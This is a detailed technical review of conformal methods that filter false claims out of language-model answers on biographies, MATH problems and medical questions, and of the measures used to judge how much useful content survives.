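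For biographies at the 80% target, Mohri and Hashimoto found that the filter removed around half of the claims from most answers. They took this as evidence that it was not simply abstaining on difficult people and leaving the other biographies unchanged. Some biographies lost far more than half. GPT-4 wrote five sentences on Zelma Wilson, covering her dates, her work on solar energy and her best-known buildings, and the filter left only "Zelma Wilson was an American architect." The paper does not separately report how many answers ended up empty.

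Claim retention can also make a filter look better than it is. GPT-4 answered one of the Natural Questions by saying that the basketball player Donovan Mitchell was picked 13th in the 2017 draft. The filtered answer describes him as "Donovan Mitchell, who is a person", evidently because the splitter had treated the fact that he is a person as a separate claim. This claim passes almost any threshold and counts towards the share of claims kept.

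The merging step is another weakness. The proof assumes that merging neither adds nor removes a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto measured the all-true rate on the lists of claims, not on the finished paragraphs, so the rate does not count any errors GPT-4 adds while joining the claims. They suggest showing users the list of claims next to the text. A developer could also have people check the merged text during calibration, but that requires more labelling.

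*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* repeated the comparison in 2026 on a larger scale, with 682 biographies and 500 MATH problems. Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B generated the answers, and the filter kept or removed whole sentences. A MATH solution counted as complete if it reached the correct final answer. At targets of 60% and above, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter left very many solutions incomplete, even though about half of the unfiltered solutions were entirely true.

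The same paper also tests a method that selects whole answers instead of deleting claims from them. It draws twenty answers per question, discards those whose combined claim scores fall below a calibrated threshold, and picks one of the rest at random. "I don't know" is always among the options and counts as correct, so this method also always has a correct response available. It abstained on hard questions and gave full-length answers to easy ones, whereas the claim filter deleted claims on both. On MATH, when it did answer, its answers were more often complete than the claim filter's.

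On biographies, the result depended on how the researchers counted refusals. The alternative gave better answers when it answered, but when refusals were included, a language model rated the claim filter's replies higher on average. The model rated a heavily cut biography above no biography. The paper cautions that real users may rate them differently.

### Allowing some false claims

Filtering can keep more text if some of the remaining claims are allowed to be false. In Mohri and Hashimoto's version of this, a filtered answer succeeds if the fraction of its remaining claims that are true is at least a. This changes only step 3, where the safe threshold becomes the lowest one for which precision is at least a at that threshold and at every higher one.

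With a = 0.7, the whole ten-claim answer is acceptable, because its precision never drops below 0.70 however many claims the filter keeps. With a = 0.8, the safe threshold is 0.82, the same as for an all-true target. Precision falls to 0.75 when the filter keeps the false claim in fourth place. It then recovers to 0.80 and 0.83, but the thresholds that give those values are not safe, because a stricter threshold has already failed.

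Mohri and Hashimoto set a, the required fraction of true claims, at 0.7 for biographies, 0.9 for Natural Questions and 0.8 for MATH. The filter removed fewer claims, but they describe the gains as small. This may be partly because many answers to search queries have fewer than ten claims, so requiring 90% of the claims to be true is the same as requiring all of them to be true. If the highest-scoring false claim is in position k, precision at that point is (k − 1)/k, which is at least 0.9 only when k is 10 or more.

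Later work controls the share of false claims directly. *IntroConformal* (2026), a filter for models that answer questions about images, chooses the least strict threshold for which at least 83% of the remaining claims are true in expectation. Because this guarantee is about precision, a long answer with one mistake no longer counts as a complete failure. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies a similar measure to medical answers. It also handles cases where the simple proof fails because a stricter threshold can delete true claims and so raise the share of false ones.

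Even when the guarantee is for partial correctness, Mohri and Hashimoto's proof works only if empty answers count as successes.

### When a step loses its basis

Deleting a false step from a mathematical solution can leave a true but misleading one behind, because each step depends on earlier ones, whereas most claims in a biography make sense alone. One of the MATH problems in Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment is to find the sum of all integers that satisfy |x| + 1 > 7 and |x + 1| ≤ 7. The correct integers are −8 and −7, which add up to −15, but GPT-4 chose −7 and 7 and gave the answer 0. The filter, set to a 90% target, deleted the false claim that −7 and 7 satisfy both conditions but kept the last step, that the sum of −7 and 7 is 0. The filtered answer counts as a success because every remaining sentence is true, even though a student reading it would still conclude that the solution is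 0.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues proposed a stricter standard for such cases, called coherent factuality. A filtered solution meets it if each step follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it. Under this standard, even a true step doesn't count if the filter has deleted a step it depends on.

To track which steps depend on which, they had GPT-4o draw a graph for each solution, with an arrow from each step to the steps that use it. For any threshold, their filter first deletes the low-scoring steps and then every step that depends on a deleted one. The calibration works as before, except that an answer's safe threshold is now the one at which the remaining steps are both true and properly supported. The guarantee still relies on the filter being able to delete everything.

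In a compound interest problem, the original filter deleted the formula but kept the sentences explaining its symbols and the step of "substituting the given values into the formula". The new filter kept the formula. In other cases, the new filter deleted the answer. One problem asked how many $1,000 pairs of shoes a woman can buy in a year if she saves $500 a month. The original filter kept the correct answer, six, but deleted the multiplication behind it, while the new filter did the reverse. Someone checking the reasoning would prefer the new filter's output, but someone who only wanted the answer would prefer the original's.

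On the MATH solutions from the 2024 experiment, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The original filter missed its targets when judged by this stricter standard. The researchers also gave the filtered solutions back to the model to complete. With a 95% target, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% when the model started from coherent fragments, but only to 26% when it started from the original filter's fragments. The method did not suit biographies, for which the graphs were nonsensical, with claims supporting each other in circles.

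A coherent solution is not necessarily informative. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the original filter. The definition of coherence also doesn't require relevance, so a valid derivation that is unrelated to the question would pass.

The stricter standard also means that strict targets remove more of the answer, because removing one doubtful step removes every step that depends on it. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) measured this loss on GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 MATH problems, which averaged 7.3 steps. Even without a filter, 81% of the solutions were fully correct. At a 97% target, the coherent filter with frequency scoring kept an average of 0.73 steps per problem, a tenth of the original number.

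Hittesdorf and colleagues replaced the frequency score with one trained to keep as many true steps as possible. The new score combined thirty features of a step, such as its place in the solution and its links to other steps. At the same target, it kept an average of 1.76 steps per solution, 141% more than the frequency score did but still less than a quarter of the original steps. The all-true rate was up to half a percentage point below the target.

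One solution shows why the frequency score did so badly. All twelve of its steps were correct, but it used Vieta's formulas, a less common technique. GPT-5-mini rarely used them when it solved the problem again, so key steps scored zero. At a 94% target, filtering by frequency deleted all twelve steps, while filtering by the trained score kept nine. At targets of 98% and 99%, filtering by the trained score removed every step of every solution, which still satisfies the guarantee.

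## Medical answers, where a 90 percent guarantee removed most of the text

A filter with a strict target can often meet it only by deleting most of an answer. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) gives the example of a patient's question, "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" GPT-3.5-Turbo answered in four sentences that the vaccine is typically recommended from age 50, that it comes in two doses two to six months apart, that people should receive it once in their lifetime, and that it is best to consult a healthcare provider. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, set to a 90% target, removed nearly all of this, while a filter with a 63% target kept almost the whole answer.

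The lower target explains only part of the difference, because the second filter also used a better confidence score, produced by a training method called conditional boosting. The 63% came from level-adaptive filtering, which sets a separate target for each question so that it keeps most of the text.

### A threshold that depends on the question

Both methods build on a filter whose threshold varies with the question. A single threshold guarantees only an average across questions. Suppose 80% of questions are about common conditions and 20% are about rare ones, and that 97% of the filtered answers on common conditions contain no false claim, compared with 62% of those on rare conditions. The overall all-true rate is then 90%, which meets the target even though 38% of the answers on rare conditions contain a false claim.

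No method can give an exact guarantee for every individual question without strong assumptions about the data, as *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) also notes. Without them, a filter would have to delete nearly everything to meet such a guarantee. Cherian and colleagues therefore guarantee the target within groups chosen in advance, such as medical topics or sources of questions.

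They start with the safe threshold of each calibration answer, as Mohri and Hashimoto do. Instead of picking one value from the sorted list, they fit a formula that predicts the safe threshold from features of the question and answer. For the medical questions, these were the lengths of both texts, the average and spread of the claims' frequency scores, and the dataset that the question came from. The fit minimises a penalty called the pinball loss:

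- (1 − α) × the shortfall, if the formula's value is below the safe threshold
- α × the excess, if it is above

At a 90% target, the penalty for a shortfall is nine times the penalty for an excess of the same size, so the best formula gives a value that is high enough for about 90% of the answers. If the features include a yes-or-no marker for each group, this also holds within each group.

The new answer's safe threshold is unknown, so the method adds the answer to the data with a trial threshold, refits the formula, and uses the largest trial threshold that does not exceed the fitted value. A small random adjustment makes the probability exactly 90% instead of at least 90%.

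### Learning a better confidence score

Conditional boosting combines several weak confidence scores into a stronger one. The medical experiment used four: the frequency score, the model's stated probability that the claim is correct when asked, the claim's position in the answer, and the probability the model assigns to the letter T when asked to label the claim T or F. The method searches for the weights that let the filter keep the most claims.

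Changing the weights also changes the threshold, which makes the search difficult. For example, doubling every score would double the threshold and keep the same claims. The training procedure therefore has to calculate how the threshold changes with the weights.

In the earlier example with nine calibration answers, the threshold for an 80% target was 0.70, which was the score of one false claim in one answer. If new weights lowered that score to 0.62 and left the others alone, the threshold would fall to 0.62 too, and the ten-claim answer would keep its seventh claim. The threshold moves at the same rate as that single score. When the threshold comes from a formula with d coefficients, d calibration answers normally lie exactly on the fit, and they determine it:

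threshold = Φ(x)ᵀ Φ_B⁻¹ S_B

Here Φ(x) is the list of the new answer's features, Φ_B is the table of features for the d answers, and S_B is the list of their safe thresholds. A small change in the weights normally leaves the same d answers on the fit, so the new answer's threshold changes at a rate determined by the rates of change of those d safe thresholds.

The filter either keeps or deletes each claim, so a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the number of claims kept. Training therefore replaces the sharp cutoff with a smooth S-shaped curve. Each training step splits the data at random, calibrates on one part, counts the surviving claims in the other and adjusts the weights. Cherian and colleagues ran 1,000 steps. The finished filter uses a sharp cutoff again and fresh calibration data, so a badly trained score can make it delete more text but cannot break the guarantee.

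The training objective counts every surviving claim, whether true or false, so keeping the false seventh claim in the ten-claim answer would count as progress. Hittesdorf and colleagues count only true claims when they train their score for step-by-step solutions. On FELM, a set of 710 problems in reasoning, mathematics, science and world knowledge, that score improved retention by up to 61% over the frequency score.

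Training can also exploit a guarantee that holds only on average. In a simulation, Cherian and colleagues compared their method with an older one that had only that kind of guarantee. The older method sometimes made more precise predictions, but it failed very often on the hardest cases, while theirs stayed close to its target throughout.

### Fixing the length and reporting the probability

A better score still leaves the developer with a fixed target and an unpredictable amount of text. Level-adaptive filtering reverses this. The developer chooses how much text to keep, and the filter reports how likely the result is to be free of false claims. In the medical experiment the aim was to keep at least 70% of the claims:

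1. Filter a set of answers at fifty evenly spaced targets.
2. For each answer, find the strictest target at which at least 70% of the claims survive, there and at every more lenient target.
3. Fit a formula that predicts this target from the features, cautious enough that about 85% of answers should keep their 70%.
4. Raise any predicted target below 50% to 50%, and lower any above 90% to 90%.
5. Calibrate the filter on separate data, using each answer's own target in the pinball loss, and show the target to the reader as a probability.

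In the ten-claim example, a 90% target left two claims and a 70% target left seven. A level-adaptive filter would aim to keep the seven claims and report a probability of about 70%.

The reported probability is useful only if it is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was a 70% chance of rain. A filter can be right on average without being calibrated, for example if it reports 50% for half of its answers and 90% for the rest when the true rate is 70% in both halves. The difference between the two numbers is then meaningless. Cherian and colleagues produced this kind of failure in a simulation by leaving the reported probability out of the features, and adding it solved the problem.

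With the right features, the guarantee covers every chosen range of probabilities I and every chosen group of questions G:

P(no false claim remains | reported probability in I, question in G) = average reported probability under the same conditions.

For example, among vaccine questions for which the filter reports between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% of the filtered answers contain no false claims. This is like requiring a weather forecaster to be calibrated in both summer and winter, not just over the whole year. The guarantee is still an average over many questions and calibration sets.

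### Results on medical questions

Cherian and colleagues tested both methods on MedLFQA, a collection of patients' questions that Jeong, Hwang and colleagues assembled from four older datasets (*OLAPH*, 2024). GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and GPT-4o split them into claims. The researchers used 1,421 questions to train the score and predict the targets. They randomly divided the rest into 2,354 calibration and 500 test questions, and repeated this 100 times.

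| Filter | Target | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency score | 90% | 24% on average |
| Learned score | 90% | 39% on average |
| Learned score and level-adaptive filtering | about 50% to 85%, depending on the question | at least 70% for most answers |

The learned score keeps about 60% more text for the same guarantee, but the filter still deletes three claims out of five. The rest of the improvement comes from accepting a weaker guarantee. The reported probabilities closely matched the measured all-true rates, so the weaker guarantee is at least accurate. The lower end of the range reflects the 50% limit in step 4, because the filter kept less text where keeping 70% of the claims would have required a target below 50%.

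These figures depend on what counts as a false claim. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that wrote the answers, also judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. Going by the sizes of the datasets, GPT-4 wrote about four fifths of the reference answers, and doctors or other experts wrote the rest. Jeong and colleagues had three medical experts compare GPT-4's answers with physicians' answers to the same questions, and the experts found that GPT-4's omitted less of the important information. But the reference answers average only about 55 to 120 words, depending on the dataset, and a true claim that the reference omits counts as false. This raises the safe thresholds, so a 90% guarantee of actual truth might remove less text than the table shows. Newer models that make fewer mistakes should also lose less text.

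### Biographies with up to three errors

In the second experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo again wrote the text, which consisted of biographies of 8,516 people from Wikipedia. Cherian and colleagues labeled the claims with a variant of FActScore. The confidence scores were less accurate here. When they required a filtered biography to have no false claims, they could rarely report a probability above 50% of meeting that standard. So they allowed up to three false claims per biography and aimed to keep 80% of the text.

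The reported probabilities were again well calibrated, but they apply to a much weaker standard. If a biography has twenty claims and the filter keeps sixteen, three of those sixteen can be false and the biography still passes. Short answers also pass more easily than before, because any biography cut to three claims passes even if all three are false. The researchers say a tolerance like this may suit tasks where errors do little harm, such as holiday suggestions.

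They also compared a single threshold with one that varied with how often people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. With the single threshold, the error rate depended on the subject's popularity. The varying threshold kept the error rate at the target for every level of popularity by retaining more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

### Adapting the threshold without choosing groups

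Whoever sets up such a filter has to decide in advance which features and groups matter. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) removes this step. The method converts each question into 32 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small neural network uses them to predict the question's safe threshold. Each claim has an uncertainty score, so lower is better. The filter divides every score by the predicted threshold, which puts easy and hard questions on the same scale, and then applies one calibrated cutoff to all questions.

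They tested this on three fairly small open models, with 300 long answers in each of eight categories, such as inventions, landmarks and films. All questions had the same 80% target. For two of the models, the results were:

| | Mistral 7B, one threshold | Mistral 7B, adaptive | Gemma 3 12B, one threshold | Gemma 3 12B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest all-true rate in any category | 73% | 79% | 68% | 77% |
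| Highest all-true rate in any category | 85% | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| Claims kept, average of the categories | 15.6% | 18.9% | 17.0% | 19.2% |

The adaptive filter brings every category closer to the target but recovers little text. With the third model, Llama 3.1 8B, claim retention rose from 17.4% to 18.4%. The filter mostly changes which claims are kept. For Gemma, it kept more claims about inventions and cities, where a single threshold had been too strict, and slightly fewer about people, where it had been too lenient. Even at an 80% target, the filter removed more than four fifths of the claims. The experiment had no medical answers and used different models and scores, so these percentages are not directly comparable with those for MedLFQA.

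Learning the groups automatically is mainly useful when nobody has labelled the questions. At a 95% target with Mistral 7B, the all-true rate in a category missed the target by an average of 1.87 percentage points with a single threshold, 0.59 with the adaptive method and 0.35 with a method given the category labels.

### What a reader can do with 63%

A 63% assurance means that, among similar answers with the same assurance, more than one in three contains at least one false claim. A patient could easily misread it as meaning that 63% of the text is true, when the true share may be much higher. If an answer makes ten independent, equally reliable claims, a 63% chance that all of them are true means that each is about 95.5% likely to be true. Under the same assumptions, each claim in a two-claim answer with a 90% assurance is about 94.9% likely to be true, so the longer answer is no less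 reliable per claim.

Real errors can cluster, so a reader can't do this conversion with confidence. The number also doesn't show which claim to doubt. A clinic could still use it to sort answers, for instance by having a doctor check everything below 80%. A probability for each claim would be more useful to a patient who wants to know which sentence to check. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) covers both approaches, calibrating the probability of each claim separately and guaranteeing the answer as a whole.

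Level-adaptive filtering also makes a poor confidence score easier to notice, because when the answer's length is fixed, readers at least see a low probability as a warning. Under a fixed target, a poor score leads to a short or empty answer, which looks like caution.

Whether to fix the accuracy target or the answer's length depends on how much harm an error would do compared with an omission. An error about a drug's maximum dose could injure someone, so a strict target makes sense even if little text remains. For general background on a condition, a longer answer with a stated risk of error is probably more useful. Cherian and colleagues mention that a filter could set stricter targets for high-stakes questions, but in their experiment they set targets based on how much text would remain. A medical service should make this choice with its clinicians, since the filter's developer doesn't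 know what readers will do with the answers.

*Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) describes a method for classification tasks, such as listing possible diagnoses, where a longer list is safer but less informative. The doctor limits the length of the list, the method estimates how likely the list is to contain the right diagnosis, and the doctor can reject the list if that probability is too low. A medical filter could similarly show an answer only if it is both long enough and likely enough to be true.

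Another option is to limit the share of false claims, as *Conformal Policy Control* does. On medical questions, its method kept more of the true claims than existing methods did.

### Which 70 percent survives

A filter can keep 70% of the claims and still delete important ones. Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024) had physicians answer 201 questions from patients and split their answers into 1,589 statements for *K-QA*, one of the datasets in MedLFQA. The physicians marked 892 statements as "must have", meaning crucial to tell the patient, and 697 as "nice to have". An average answer therefore has about eight statements, of which four or five are crucial. A filter that deletes two of eight claims keeps 75% and meets the retention goal, but both deleted claims could be crucial.

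The draft may be incomplete before any filtering. The best model that Manes and colleagues tested covered only 67.7% of the crucial statements. If a filter then kept 70% of the claims, including 70% of the crucial ones, coverage would fall to about 47%.

Deleting part of a recommendation can also make the rest dangerous. One of the crucial statements is that the recommended treatment for high blood pressure in people with diabetes includes either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB (two types of blood pressure drug), but not both. If a program split this into three claims and the filter deleted "not both", the two remaining claims would be true, but a patient might conclude that the drugs can be combined.

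A retention goal could count only the crucial claims, or give them more weight. MedLFQA lists must-have and nice-to-have statements separately for its questions, but Cherian and colleagues counted all claims equally. Labelling claims by importance is expensive if physicians do it and less reliable if a model does. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), GPT-4o picked out the must-have statements for a set of medical questions. It agreed with a medical student on 80.9% of a sample of 293 statements, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect).

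## New measures for filtered answers drawn from reference texts

Researchers can check whether a filtered answer still answers the question, instead of grading each claim by importance. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied how often filtered answers are still useful. They gave the model a text that contained the answer, or the knowledge needed to work it out, so missing information could not explain an empty result.

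This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program fetches documents and a model answers from them. Searches sometimes return the wrong documents, so Chen and colleagues supplied a suitable text themselves instead of searching. Any loss of useful content therefore had to come from the model or the filter.

### Data and models

The study used three datasets:

- 601 biographies. The prompt asked for a paragraph about a person, and the reference text was the person's Wikipedia page.
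- 1,050 competition problems from MATH. The reference text was background that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote for each problem. Its instructions were to state the relevant theorems and formulas without solving any part of the problem.
- 1,000 search queries from Natural Questions. The dataset has a long and a short answer to each query. The long one served as the reference text and the short one as the correct result.

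The researchers used thirteen open models from four families, ranging from a SmolLM2 model with 135 million parameters to a gpt-oss model with 117 billion. GPT-5-nano split answers into claims, decided which claims the reference supported and merged the surviving ones. In many of the experiments it also wrote the answers.

The reference text improved the answers before filtering in every model family the researchers compared. On a subset of 198 lesser-known people, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters did about as well with the Wikipedia page as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

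### Four measures

An answer to "When did the Forth Bridge open?" might contain three true claims: that the bridge is in Scotland, that it carries trains and that it opened in 1890. If a filter deletes only the last claim, the reader no longer learns the date, but the answer still counts as a success under the all-true rate because nothing left in it is false. Power, the share of true claims kept, is 67%, the same as if the filter had deleted the claim about Scotland instead.

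Chen and colleagues proposed four measures to catch such losses:

- Non-empty rate is the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- Non-vacuous empirical factuality is the all-true rate among the non-empty answers only.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of all answers that contain enough correct information to infer the answer to the question.
- Conditional sufficient correctness is the share of answers that are still sufficient after filtering, out of those that were sufficient before.

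The filtered Forth Bridge answer is non-empty and entirely true, but not sufficient. The researchers also used plain correctness, meaning agreement with the official answer. They consider it too strict for partly correct answers, and it doesn't apply to biographies, which have no official answer.

The four measures can disagree completely. Suppose four systems, each consisting of a model and a filter, answer the same ten questions.

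| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers sufficient before filtering | 8 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Non-empty answers after filtering | 2 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Non-empty answers with every claim true | 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Answers sufficient after filtering | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| All-true rate | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Non-empty rate | 20% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | 100% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
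| Sufficient correctness | 20% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | 25% | 38% | 100% | 78% |

Each new measure has a different winner, and the all-true rate ranks the systems in exactly the opposite order to sufficient correctness.

System B has the best non-empty rate because it never returns a blank, but seven of its ten answers don't answer the question. All seven could be as uninformative as "Donovan Mitchell, who is a person". System A has the best non-vacuous factuality because both of its answers are entirely true. This measure ignores its eight blanks, just as FActScore ignores refusals, so a filter can raise it by blanking doubtful answers.

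An answer has sufficient correctness if it includes enough correct information, whatever else it includes. System D scores best on this measure, although three of its nine answers contain a false claim. Deleting claims rarely helps an answer meet this standard, so a developer who looked only at this measure would switch the filter off.

System C has perfect conditional sufficient correctness because its filter spoiled none of the four good drafts. The measure leaves out the other six drafts, which were inadequate before filtering, so it tests the filter rather than the whole system.

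None of the four measures counts the answers that are both entirely true and sufficient. For system D, that number could be anything from four to six. TruthfulQA reported the equivalent figure, the share of answers that were both true and informative, which is probably what a user would most want to know.

Conditional sufficient correctness is also easy to misread. The paper's appendix calculates it as

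answers sufficient after filtering / answers sufficient before filtering.

Sufficient correctness has the same numerator as the conditional measure but divides by the total number of answers, so it can never be higher. Chen and colleagues report that the conditional measure consistently matched or exceeded sufficient correctness, and in one caption they take this as a sign that filtering largely preserves useful content. But system A also scores higher on the conditional measure (25% against 20%), and its filter ruined six of eight sufficient answers. Only a conditional score close to 100% would support the caption. Dividing sufficient correctness by the conditional measure gives the share of drafts that were sufficient before filtering, which is 80% for system A.

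### The automatic judge

GPT-5-nano labeled each claim as supported or not and each answer as sufficient or not. To check the claim labels, Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 claims from the biographies. GPT-5-nano's labels matched one student's on 76.5% of these claims and the other's on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%.

The researchers conclude that the model performs on par with individual people. That seems fair, but the human standard was low. The fact-checkers in the original FActScore study agreed with each other on 88% to 96% of their labels. Some agreement is also due to chance. Two people who each labelled a random 80% of the claims as supported would agree 68% of the time.

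Labelling mistakes distort the all-true rate more than they distort precision, because a single wrong label changes the verdict on a whole answer. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims would fail 40% of the ten-claim answers that contain no errors. A filter can still meet its target if the same judge labels the calibration set, but the guarantee then applies to what the judge accepts.

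The paper has no such check for sufficiency decisions, which are harder. Natural Questions is the easiest case, because it is usually clear whether the short answer remains after filtering. On MATH, the reference text omits the answer by design, and the prompt for judging sufficiency doesn't supply it either, so GPT-5-nano had to determine whether a solution was right without being given the answer.

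It isn't clear what "sufficient" means for a biography, because a request for one has no single answer to infer. The judge must return 1 if the text has a sufficient amount of correct information and 0 if it doesn't, but the prompt includes no minimum amount or list of essential facts. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter cut one biography to "Zelma Wilson was an American architect", which might pass or fail depending on the judge. Since the score is either 1 or 0, a biography cut from twenty facts to eight could score the same as the original.

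### Strict targets and the choice of scorer

Chen and colleagues tested targets from 75% to 95%. At the stricter targets, filters kept only a limited share of the true claims whichever scorer they used, and many outputs were vacuous. The paper gives most of these results as graphs, but *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives exact figures for a similar set-up. In that paper, raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the non-empty rate from 81% to 21%, while the all-true rate among non-empty answers rose only from 77% to 89%.

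The study compared two kinds of confidence scorer, because better scores let the filter keep more text. The first is a language model that reads the claim and the reference text and returns a confidence score. The second is an entailment model, a much smaller program that determines whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The study tested three versions of the entailment scorer. One compared the claim with the whole reference text. The other two compared it with each sentence separately. One of these averaged the results, leaving out neutral sentences, and the other treated the claim as contradicted if any sentence contradicted it.

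The researchers tried sixteen prompting strategies for the language-model scorers. Asking for a number worked better than asking for true or false, and averaging several replies also helped. Asking the scorer to reason step by step or to point out the evidence made no consistent difference. Giving the scorer the reference text let the filter keep more true claims and left fewer answers empty, especially at strict targets.

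Graded scores have an advantage over binary ones because of how calibration works. Suppose a scorer can only return 0 or 1, and a fifth of the calibration answers contain a false claim that scored 1. For a 90% target, the threshold is then 1, and because a claim must score above the threshold to be kept, the filter deletes every claim. A scorer with finer gradations could still separate the most certain claims from the rest.

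Larger language models were not reliably better scorers. Performance improved with size among the Llama models, got worse among the Qwen3 models and followed no pattern among the SmolLM2 models. At a 95% target, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters matched one with 32 billion on both sufficiency measures, on all three datasets. This may not mean that the two models score equally well, because good and bad scorers will look alike if the target is so strict that most of the text is removed.

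On biographies, the entailment model that read the whole reference text matched or beat the language-model scorers. On MATH, the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty. This is expected because a Wikipedia page states most biographical facts outright, whereas a step such as "so x = 7" doesn't appear in a list of theorems. An earlier comparison, *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality*, generally favoured language models with access to the reference, so the advantage of small entailment models is not settled even for text-based answers.

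Chen and colleagues say that the entailment models need over 100 times less computation. Their own estimates, for a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply (a token is a word or part of one), give a smaller saving:

| Model | Operations, in trillions | Multiple of the entailment model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, the whole-text entailment model | 0.49 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.8 | 67 |
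| DeepSeek-R1 | 150 | 306 |

Only DeepSeek-R1 exceeds 100, and it was not one of the scorers in the experiments. Averaging five replies would increase a language model's computation three- to fivefold, depending on whether it must process the prompt again for each reply, so the claim could hold for the full procedure. Even a 29-fold saving matters when the scorer must run on every claim.

### Calibration answers from another model

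The conformal guarantee depends on new answers resembling the calibration answers. To see what happens when they don't, Chen and colleagues filtered Qwen3-4B's answers using two calibration sets of fifty answers each. One contained GPT-4's answers from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment, and the other contained Qwen3-4B's own answers.

With GPT-4's answers, the all-true rate could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop was large on MATH. Some entailment scorers stayed on target, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they no longer did so when Llama-3.2-3B replaced Qwen3-4B. The researchers conclude that developers must collect calibration answers with the same model and scorer that they will deploy. Each model upgrade would then require a new calibration set.

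The change of model may not explain the whole drop. People labelled GPT-4's answers, whereas GPT-5-nano labelled the others, so the standards may have differed. Small shortfalls could also be due to chance, because with fifty calibration answers and a 90% target, the long-run all-true rate has a standard deviation of about four percentage points.

*CoFact* describes a partial remedy for when the questions change over time. It repeatedly estimates how the new questions differ from the old ones and gives more weight to the calibration answers that resemble the new ones. Reweighting can't prepare a filter for a kind of error that never occurs in the calibration set, because the set has no examples of that error to weight more heavily.

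### Planted false claims

Chen and colleagues tested that situation by planting false claims, which they call distractors, in the test answers. GPT-5-nano created these by rewriting true claims as plausible false ones. A second prompt asked whether a language model might have made the same mistake, and if not, GPT-5-nano tried again.

In one example from the instructions, the reference text credits Gustave Eiffel with the design of the Eiffel Tower, and the distractor names Stephen Sauvestre instead. Sauvestre was an architect who worked on the design, so the distractor is false only according to the reference text.

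The researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with distractors and left the calibration set unchanged. The all-true rate fell sharply as the share of distractors grew. On MATH it fell rapidly even at 10%, perhaps because changing one number can make a step false. A very strict target could raise the all-true rate again, but the filter would also remove a substantial number of true claims.

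Even a few distractors can sharply reduce the share of answers that are entirely true. Suppose a filter produces entirely true answers 90% of the time without distractors, and each distractor independently has a 20% chance of getting through. Adding one distractor per answer lowers the rate to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and adding five lowers it to 0.9 × 0.8⁵, or about 29%.

The obvious response is to plant distractors in the calibration set as well. Chen and colleagues tried this with distractors in place of 25% of the true claims in the test answers:

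- With 10% in the calibration set, the all-true rate was still far below the target.
- With 25%, it rose to the target.
- With 50%, the filter became stricter than necessary.

Matching the share of distractors in the two sets restored the guarantee, but many more answers ended up empty than when neither set contained distractors. The loss was even greater on MATH. In practice, a developer wouldn't know what share of distractors to add.

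In the earlier example with nine calibration answers and an 80% target, the threshold was the eighth-lowest safe threshold, 0.70, and the ten-claim answer kept six claims, five of them true. If distractors that score 0.95 appear in the three calibration answers whose safe thresholds were 0.20, 0.35 and 0.55, those three thresholds rise to 0.95, and the eighth-lowest threshold becomes 0.95 too. The ten-claim answer then keeps only its top claim, although nothing in it has changed.

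These conditions are harsh because GPT-5-nano saw the reference text while inventing the distractors and kept only convincing ones. A model that answers from the right text would probably make far fewer mistakes of this kind. The results therefore indicate how a filter fails under attack but don't measure how often it would fail in ordinary use. The choice of scorer also matters here. In *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality*, entailment models let through the smallest share of false claims after some had been planted.

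### Whether an empty answer is a failure

Chen and colleagues count an empty answer as a failure if the reference text contains the information needed. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* calls empty responses vacuous and also reports the all-true rate without them. A developer could instead treat an empty answer as an abstention, made because no claim is safe enough, and choose the target according to how many empty answers are acceptable in the application.

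Which view is right depends partly on the setting. If a search returns nothing relevant, declining to answer is usually right. Chen and colleagues excluded that case by supplying the reference text, so in their experiments a blank answer always means the reader missed something the system could have provided. Their argument is weaker for MATH, where the reference text gives only background and the model may be unable to solve the problem.

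A blank answer can be the model's fault rather than the filter's. Suppose the reference text gives 1890 as the year the Forth Bridge opened. If the model writes 1980 and the filter deletes it, the model is at fault, and the blank is better than a wrong date. If the model writes 1890 and the filter deletes it, the filter has removed a correct answer. The non-empty rate counts both blanks the same way, while conditional sufficient correctness counts only the second against the filter. A developer deciding whether to loosen the threshold or replace the model needs to know which case is more common.

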